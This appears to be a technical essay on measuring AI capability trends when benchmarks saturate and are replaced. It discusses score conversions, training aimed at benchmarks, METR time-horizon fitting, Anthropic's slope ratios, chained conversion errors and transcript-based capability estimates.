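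A second component distorts the conversion when the original and the successor weight it differently. For example, the original might consist of mathematics problems and the successor might add programming. A conversion fitted to models from many developers would then give Claude models converted scores that are too high, because it would treat their programming results as evidence of mathematical ability they don't have. The trend would show a jump whether Anthropic took the lead after the change or held it throughout, because the earlier scores came from mathematics alone. A trend would avoid this error only if it used successor scores alone.

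The opening table on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives no support for a separate conversion for each company. Three of Anthropic's Claude models lost 12 or 13 points between versions, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 8 and its GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. OpenAI's two models differ more from each other than either does from the Claude models. If Astra had been the only OpenAI model in the table, there would have seemed to be a difference between the two companies.

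### Training aimed at a benchmark

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish leakage from "training on the test task". If a developer adds many multiple-choice questions to the training data because MMLU uses that format, the model will score higher than an equally capable one that rarely saw such questions, even though the developer hasn't cheated. They found that on MMLU and GSM8K, newer base models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This advantage largely disappeared when they gave all the models the same additional training for each task.

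The finding concerns modest open models, not the frontier, but it shows that a change in how models are trained can look like a change in the pace of progress. It also suggests that evaluators who can train the models themselves can correct for this by giving each one the same fine-tuning before scoring it on both benchmarks. They can't do this with a closed model whose developer doesn't offer fine-tuning.

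Ho and colleagues looked for a broader effect by comparing benchmarks that developers report with benchmarks they don't. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so that the two sets would be similarly difficult, and chose the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with scores for the most models. They estimated every model's capability from each set separately, placing one benchmark in both sets to put the two estimates on the same scale. They repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results.

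Reported benchmarks had the 0.12-unit advantage mentioned earlier, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at 0.55 units a year (a sixth, according to the paper). Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference at least that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the shared benchmark, so the advantage is not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

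The average also covers all developers and dates. A constant advantage of 0.12 units would not change the slope of a trend measured only on reported benchmarks, but a change in which benchmark developers target would. If developers had targeted the original while it was in use and had not yet had time to target the successor, the first scores after the switch would be too low. The trend would dip, then rise too fast as developers began targeting the successor.

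### Agreement on ranks and on distances

People who argue for a common scale usually cite rank correlations, which measure only whether two benchmarks put models in the same order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much this agreement shows. It estimates how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of capability, so it needs a capability scale on which the distances between models are meaningful. Zhu fitted one to 4,605 scores for 782 models and linked older and newer models through ten anchor benchmarks. Each anchor had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated recent models.

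The anchors ranked models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.809 between pairs. Agreement was weakest between GSM8K and the older tests of knowledge. Zhu also took five benchmarks with results for individual questions, estimated models' abilities from each benchmark's results, and compared those rankings with the ranking on the overall scale. The median correlation was 0.728, but it was only 0.098 for a set of chess puzzles, so a model's overall rank barely predicted its rank on those puzzles.

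Next, Zhu tested whether each anchor works the same way for models from different years. The test compares models of equal overall capability. If later models still score higher on GSM8K, for example, GSM8K is easier for them than the scale implies. Scores flatten near a benchmark's ceiling, which can produce a false difference, so Zhu allowed for this. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, a set of school science questions. MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and WeirdML passed.

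Leakage could cause this, since the six anchors that failed had been public for longer than two of the three that passed. But models from different years also differ in their training, and the older anchors rely heavily on developers' self-reported scores. A more direct test would compare models released before and after each benchmark came out. Zhu couldn't run this test for seven of the ten anchors because almost all the models in the data were newer than those benchmarks. Splitting the models by developer flagged only three anchors, two of them narrowly.

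Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models stayed almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in price at constant capability slowed from 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in those estimates, it slowed from 40% to 29%, a change within the uncertainty.

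A capability trend need not change as much as the price estimate did. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 between-model standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six. Most of the change in the price estimate came from the relation between price and capability, which became about half as steep. Even so, the comparison shows that a rank correlation of 0.998 doesn't guarantee that quantities calculated from the distances between models are reliable.

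### Whether models are becoming less alike

If models were growing more specialised, a conversion fitted to older ones would become less suitable with each release. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, presents some evidence of such specialisation. He divided models into four periods and calculated, for each period, how much of the variation in scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval) the first principal component explained.

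| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall after early 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. The last figure in particular means very little, because with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variation. The later models also have similar scores near the top of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, where noise makes up more of the variation.

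A calculation on more models gave a milder result. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed the part of each score predicted by a steady rise over time, the first component still explained 77%. So models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others, though less uniformly than the raw scores suggest.

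After removing the first component, Krakauer also found that MATH and GPQA Diamond still rose and fell together, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, while most other pairs moved in opposite directions. The negative correlations largely result from the method. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The two positive pairs, however, suggest that a successor made of hard science questions would match an original made of hard mathematics better than an original made of simple arithmetic.

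### A biased trend with perfect rankings

A change in training methods can bias a converted trend even if the conversion is exactly right for every paired model and both benchmarks rank all models identically. Suppose the paired models follow $x = 10 + 2y$, where $x$ is the original score and $y$ is the successor score, and the best original score then rises by 10 points a year. With unchanged training methods, the best successor score would rise by 5 points a year. But developers adopt a method that suits the successor's tasks better than the original's and adds another point each year, so the best successor score rises by 6 points a year.

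| Years after the change | True original score | Successor score with old methods | Successor score with new methods | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 26 | 62 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 32 | 74 |
| 3 | 80 | 35 | 38 | 86 |

The models are in the same order in every column, so the rank correlation is 1. But the converted trend rises by 12 points a year instead of 10, which makes progress appear to have sped up by 20%. A fitted $b$ of 2.4 produced the same converted scores earlier. More paired models from before the change would have corrected that error, but they wouldn't correct this one, because they would only add evidence for a conversion that no longer applies.

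If the new method gave a one-time gain of 2 points on the successor, the converted scores would jump by 4 points and then rise at the right pace, so separate slopes on each side of the jump would be correct. Reasoning models could produce either pattern, depending on whether their extra advantage on the successor stays constant or grows as developers extend the training.

The successor scores in the table are correct. The models improved by 6 points a year at the successor's tasks, and that is the right figure for anyone interested in those tasks. The error comes from converting the gain into points on the original benchmark, where the models improved less than the conversion implies. To find this error, an evaluator has to keep running some new models on the original. Such a run would give 70% in the second year, where the conversion gives 74%, and 80% in the third year, where the conversion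 gives 86%. A few recent models that use the new training method are more useful for this check than many old ones, but they are also the most likely to be near the original's ceiling.

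## What happens outside the range where both benchmarks separate models

In the invented table from the opening section, models F and G both scored 97% on the original benchmark but were 15 points apart on the successor. A later model that scores 95% on the successor would presumably also score about 97% on the original. This conversion is correct but useless for tracking a trend, because progress would appear to stop at about 97%.

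To continue the trend, an analyst has to move to a scale without a ceiling, such as log-odds, a capability index or hours of human work. On such a scale, F and G could be six months or three years of progress apart, and their scores on the original benchmark don't show which. Models A and B, which both scored 0% on the successor, have the same problem at the other end. Adding more paired models like these wouldn't help. The analyst has to assume a curve, which then determines the distances outside the overlap range.

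### Two curves that agree in the middle

Suppose two analysts model scores on a benchmark using a capability scale where zero corresponds to a score of 50%. One might assume a logistic curve with a slope parameter of 0.2, and the other a straight line that rises 5 percentage points per unit and stops at 0% and 100%. The two are equally steep at the midpoint, because a logistic curve rises there by a quarter of its slope parameter per unit.

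| Score | Units above the midpoint, logistic | Units above the midpoint, line |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 23.0 | 9.8 |

If the best model scores 50% one year, 70% the next and 95% the year after, the acceleration ratio is about 2.5 on the logistic curve and 1.25 on the line.

Real scores are little help in choosing between the logistic curve and the clipped line. At any given capability, the two curves are at most 12 percentage points apart, and between scores of 30% and 70% they differ by only about a point. The 12-point gap is close to the typical error in Ho and colleagues' comparison of the two forms, described earlier. In that comparison, the logistic accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line for 86.8%. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of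 fit against the number of fitted parameters, slightly favoured the logistic.

One reason to prefer the logistic anyway is that most benchmarks contain a few tasks much harder than the rest, whereas a clipped line implies that every model above a certain capability solves every task. This supports a curve with some kind of tail, but it doesn't show how long the tail should be. Undetected errors in the answer key add to the uncertainty. If 3% of the keyed answers are wrong, a score of 95% is about 98% of what is attainable, which would put the model 19.3 units above the logistic's midpoint instead of 14.7.

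### New benchmarks that nearly every model fails

Low scores on a new benchmark cause a similar problem. Under the logistic formula, a model that scores 2% could be 19.5 units below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.2, or 9.7 units below if it is 0.4. Estimating the slope requires scores from models of different strengths, and scores this low are mostly noise.

If a new benchmark has 50 problems, a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, two models with index values of 140 and 145 should solve 0.9 and 2.4 problems on average. If the difficulty is instead just over 151 and the slope is 0.4, they should solve 0.6 and 3.8. One run of each model would not be enough to tell these two cases apart, but their difficulties differ by nearly 9 index points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier since September 2024, that is more than seven months of progress.

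The fit by Ho and colleagues probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and the formula suggests why. If the fitted slope is too shallow, the fitted difficulty has to be too high to explain the same low scores. A weak model that guesses or has memorised one answer makes the slope shallower by flattening the lower end of the curve. If every model scores zero, the scores put a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper limit.

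Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty inflates the capability estimate of the first model that does well on it. If a later model scores 30% on this benchmark, its estimate from that score alone would be 156 under the first set of values and 149 under the second. Other benchmarks would moderate the estimate, but few others may be hard enough to be informative. An apparent acceleration that depends on the newest benchmarks can therefore shrink once more models have taken them, even though the models haven't changed.

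### METR's estimates at the edge of its task suite

METR's time horizons had reached the edge of their range by early 2026. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR explained a fitting error that had distorted the horizons of the strongest and weakest models, and tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

The error came from regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme estimates by penalising them. For each model, METR's software chose the horizon $h$ and steepness $\beta$ that maximised

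$$10 \times \log L - \beta^2$$

where $L$ is a weighted likelihood of the model's successes and failures. The second term made every curve slightly too shallow. For a model in the middle of the range, with many tasks both longer and shorter than its horizon, this hardly moves the point where the curve crosses 50%. But a strong model has few tasks longer than its horizon, so a shallower curve crosses 50% later and the horizon comes out too long. For a weak model it comes out too short.

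The error therefore stretched the trend at both ends. METR fixed it on 3 March by making the penalty negligible, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR had found for the period since 2023.

Even after the correction, the horizon estimate was still sensitive to failures on very short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then, had a corrected horizon of 12 hours. METR tried changing its results to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the horizon fell to 9 hours. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer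 task length.

METR then tried eleven other ways to fit the data. Some used curves with thicker tails, two capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and others assumed no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models, which puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. Several others did about as well as the standard method, so METR's tasks don't show which curve to use beyond their range.

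Human task times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore probably overestimates, just as the highest scores on a noisy test are partly luck. METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% shorter, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR stressed that this adjustment is very uncertain because it is itself an extrapolation.

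A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon just as much. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removed the five RE-Bench research problems, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its published confidence intervals account for this and often span a factor of two in each direction.

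In May 2026, METR warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6's fitted curve implies a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task, so METR has almost no evidence about the lower third of the curve. For a model with a 30-hour horizon, the suite would contain no tasks beyond the 50% point. METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report and called for longer tasks, which it began to add later that year.

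### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic had too few hard benchmarks when it tried to measure whether its own progress was speeding up. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, introduced a private version of Epoch's index. According to Anthropic, the private index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal and public scores, so the values aren't comparable with Epoch's.

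Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The card gives the resulting range as 1.86 to 4.3, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the card, lists the slopes behind it:

| Model at the bend | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
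|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is nearly the same each time, so almost all the variation comes from the later slope. With the bend at Opus 4.6, only Mythos Preview lies after it, and the two models came out about two months apart. An error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by about 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope. Anthropic later gave a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8 for the model, so an error that large is easily possible.

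Anthropic attributed part of the uncertainty to the benchmarks, most of which lie below Mythos Preview's level. It also warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score. It refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that its trajectory had bent upward before Mythos Preview, but that the slope alone could not show why. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, though it could not publish the details.

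Anthropic's more recent intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect when many scores are near the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 an index value of 162.0 and an interval from 158.2 to 169.0, which extends 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above it. Opus 5's interval is similarly lopsided. These intervals come from refitting the scale to random subsets of the benchmarks, so they would not reveal a fault that nearly all the benchmarks share.

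With later models, the acceleration looked less like a change of slope. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, place Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, or about five months of progress, and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line. By September, Anthropic described the jump as a one-time event that shifted the whole line upward.

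This reading is probably right, but a slope ratio could not have supported it in April. Fitting a bend turns a sudden gain into a steeper slope, as it did when reasoning models arrived in Epoch's data, and the sooner after the gain someone fits the bend, the steeper the slope. A ratio of 4.3 was also compatible with one good model followed by a return to the old pace.

### From a capability score to hours of work

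Another way past the ceiling is to convert capability into a quantity that people can interpret. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation between their capability score $C$ and METR's original time horizons:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of $e^{3.69 \times 0.55}$, or 7.6, each year and doubles about every 4.1 months. The paper's main text rounds the doubling time to 5 months, but its own calculation gives 4. Uncertainty in the pace alone allows a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

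| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Relation above, 0.55 units a year | Since 2023 | 4.1 months |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| METR, both suites combined | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
| WeirdML time horizons | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |

METR's figure for the same period is very close, although it comes from a partly new set of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between the index and the horizon to METR's earlier horizons for many of the same models. It still suggests that the relation held after METR changed the tasks.

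*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different set of tasks, the machine-learning tasks in the WeirdML benchmark, and finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). It uses language models to predict how long the tasks would take humans. It acknowledges that there is no ground truth for these predictions and that the author's own estimates for three tasks suggest they are much too long. The resulting horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but the horizons grow at a similar rate to METR's.

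A stricter test uses a model released after the data behind the relation. The relation gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours. Six months of growth at the same pace would bring the frontier to 8.3 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. For Opus 4.6, METR measured 12 hours with its standard curve and about 8 hours with a curve equally steep for all models. The extrapolation passed this test, but its error is almost 50% or nearly zero depending on which curve METR uses.

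Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives this figure only if a week has 168 hours, so the forecast is about 2,800 hours of human work, more than 90 times the longest task in METR's suite. The interval allows for uncertainty in the slope, but nobody has measured whether the relation between capability and horizon stays the same over that range.

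Naam's comparison with tasks inside OpenAI and Google, described earlier, casts doubt on what such a number means. The choice of curve doesn't explain the 33- to 41-fold gap he found, because METR's alternative fits mostly raise the 80% horizons of recent models, which would widen the gap. The main reply is still that METR's contractors are slower than people who know the code.

METR's own testing partly supports Naam. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, reproduced in Anthropic's September card, METR found the model especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plentiful feedback, but below expert level on work that needed research judgement. METR suspects that much AI research offers less feedback than evaluations do. If so, a horizon extrapolated from benchmarks could double every four months and still be a poor guide to how soon a model could do four months of a researcher's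 work.

### Tasks of intermediate difficulty

The most direct remedy is to measure the gap instead of assuming its size. An evaluator can add tasks that are somewhat harder than the original benchmark's but still within reach of the models it separates well. In the example of the two curves above, an intermediate set of tasks could have a curve of the same kind, with its midpoint 10 units above the original's.

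| Score on the original | Intermediate score if both curves are logistic | Intermediate score if both are straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 20% |
| 95% | 72% | 45% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same score for the first model, so that model can connect the two sets. For the second model, the scores differ by 27 points. Running the second model on the intermediate tasks would show which curve is more accurate, and the analyst would no longer have to rely on the last few points below the original benchmark's ceiling.

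This is hard to arrange afterwards, because evaluators need the intermediate tasks while models in the middle of the original benchmark's range are still available. It also helps only once. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in Time Horizon 1.1, and the suite was nearly saturated again within weeks of its release. Evaluators can't quickly produce tasks that take a person a week, and Anthropic's trouble with Mythos Preview suggests that even a large developer has few benchmarks hard enough for the newest models.

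### Errors over several replacements

Linking each new benchmark to the last as soon as their ranges overlap avoids long extrapolations, but each link adds its own error. If successor 1 points are worth $b_1$ original points, successor 2 points are worth $b_2$ successor 1 points, and so on, then a point on the $k$th successor is worth

$$b_1 \times b_2 \times \cdots \times b_k$$

original points. Small independent errors in the factors grow with the square root of $k$. Errors in the same direction multiply.

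| Number of links | Typical error if 10% errors are independent | Error if every $b$ is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 22% | 61% |
| 10 | 32% | 159% |

The last column matters because some errors have a consistent direction. If an analyst uses ordinary regression with a correlation of 0.9, each conversion shrinks the slope by 10%, and after five links steady progress appears to have slowed by 41%. The noise in short, hard benchmarks also makes linear matching understate each $b$. The error was 5% in the earlier example, and five such links would make progress look 23% slower. An error of 10% per link is also plausible. Although METR's two suites share more than a hundred tasks, the conversion between them had a $b$ of 0.79 or 0.94, depending on whether the fit included the two versions of GPT-4.

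Comparing progress on the latest benchmark with progress on the one before it depends on the $b$ of a single link, while comparing it with progress on the original benchmark depends on the $b$ of every link in the chain. An acceleration ratio for two neighbouring periods at the end of the chain can therefore be sound even when the chain is too long to support any comparison with the first years.

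A joint fit such as Epoch's reduces the independent errors because many routes connect the same benchmarks, but each refit changes past values. Anthropic also refits its whole index whenever it adds data. Claude Mythos 5 had a value of 161.3 in June and 159.5 in September. The shift is well within the stated uncertainty, but it can mislead someone who combines the two cards. In the September edition, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points better than Mythos 5. Subtracting Mythos 5's June value from Mythos 5.1's September value would give a gain of only 0.7.

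A joint fit also can't correct an error that its links share. If the true curves have longer or shorter tails than the logistic, every generation of benchmarks will be slightly misplaced relative to the last, and adding routes of the same kind won't reveal the error.

### Reading transcripts of solved tasks

When two models solve every task, one may still solve them more cleanly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether records of how models solved easy tasks can predict their performance on hard ones.

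The researchers simulated saturation with past data. They divided model releases into half-years and used seven or eight models from one half-year as references for eight models from the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods only transcripts of correct solutions to those tasks, so the predictions could not depend on the number of correct answers. They then estimated each new model's true capability from the remaining, harder tasks and compared it with the prediction.

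The best method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 new models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. This means the typical error fell from about 1.2 capability units to 0.5. Methods based on transcript length and style, on numerical summaries of the text, or on scoring one transcript at a time were not significantly better than the baseline overall.

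The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it gives every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A forecast from the earlier trend would have been harder to beat. An analyst who wants to measure the trend can't build it into the estimates, but the comparison still doesn't show how much the transcripts add to what people would have expected anyway.

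| Subject | Baseline error | Error with paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically significant. Transcripts in those subjects record many decisions and tool calls, which may give the judge more to compare. The method also beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, even without access to their reasoning. Its errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest reference model, which is encouraging for a method meant to work past the ceiling.

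But the method failed when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, with references from before reasoning models, the mean squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. Predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding their reasoning from the judge only roughly halved the error. The method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten earlier and recent tests in mathematics and science.

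This is a serious weakness for a trend because the method would have hidden much of the improvement in the early-2025 models, which were the ones that made progress speed up. The method depends on a stable relation between how a model works and how capable it is, just as an extrapolated conversion depends on a stable relation between two benchmarks. But its errors have different causes, so it could serve as a check on the extrapolation. If transcripts and an extrapolated curve give different estimates for a new model, the evaluator has a reason to run that model on harder tasks before reporting a change of pace.

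### Whether capability has a natural unit

*General capability*, a forum essay, argues that there are no right distances between models for any of these remedies to find beyond the overlap range. A small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, and a large step can be a small one. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, have a unit because a given gap corresponds to a given chance of winning, but that chance has no meaning outside the contest. The essay compares Epoch's index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

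If the upper half of any fitted capability scale is stretched by a factor of two, and the benchmarks' curves are stretched in the same way, every expected score stays the same. Progress that was steady on the original scale now doubles in pace when it reaches the upper half. The logistic formula rules out this stretched version because its curves are no longer logistic, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

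Ho and colleagues accept that an absolute capability score is hard to interpret, but argue that many uses of the scale don't need an interpretation. A gap can be expressed as a multiple of a familiar one, such as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hours of human work are a unit that exists outside the benchmarks, although an extra hour, or an extra doubling, may not be equally difficult everywhere. If an index built by one fixed rule has risen in a straight line for years, a departure from that line is worth explaining even if the unit is arbitrary. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it judged Mythos Preview against its steady earlier trend.

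This defence works inside the overlap range, where many benchmarks with different slopes would have to bend together to create a false departure from the trend. Above that range, a departure may come from the models or from an untested part of the curve. Claims about time lags avoid this problem because they need only a common test. If one developer's model matches another's score on the same benchmark eight months later, under the same conditions, the lag is eight months on any scale that rises with the score.
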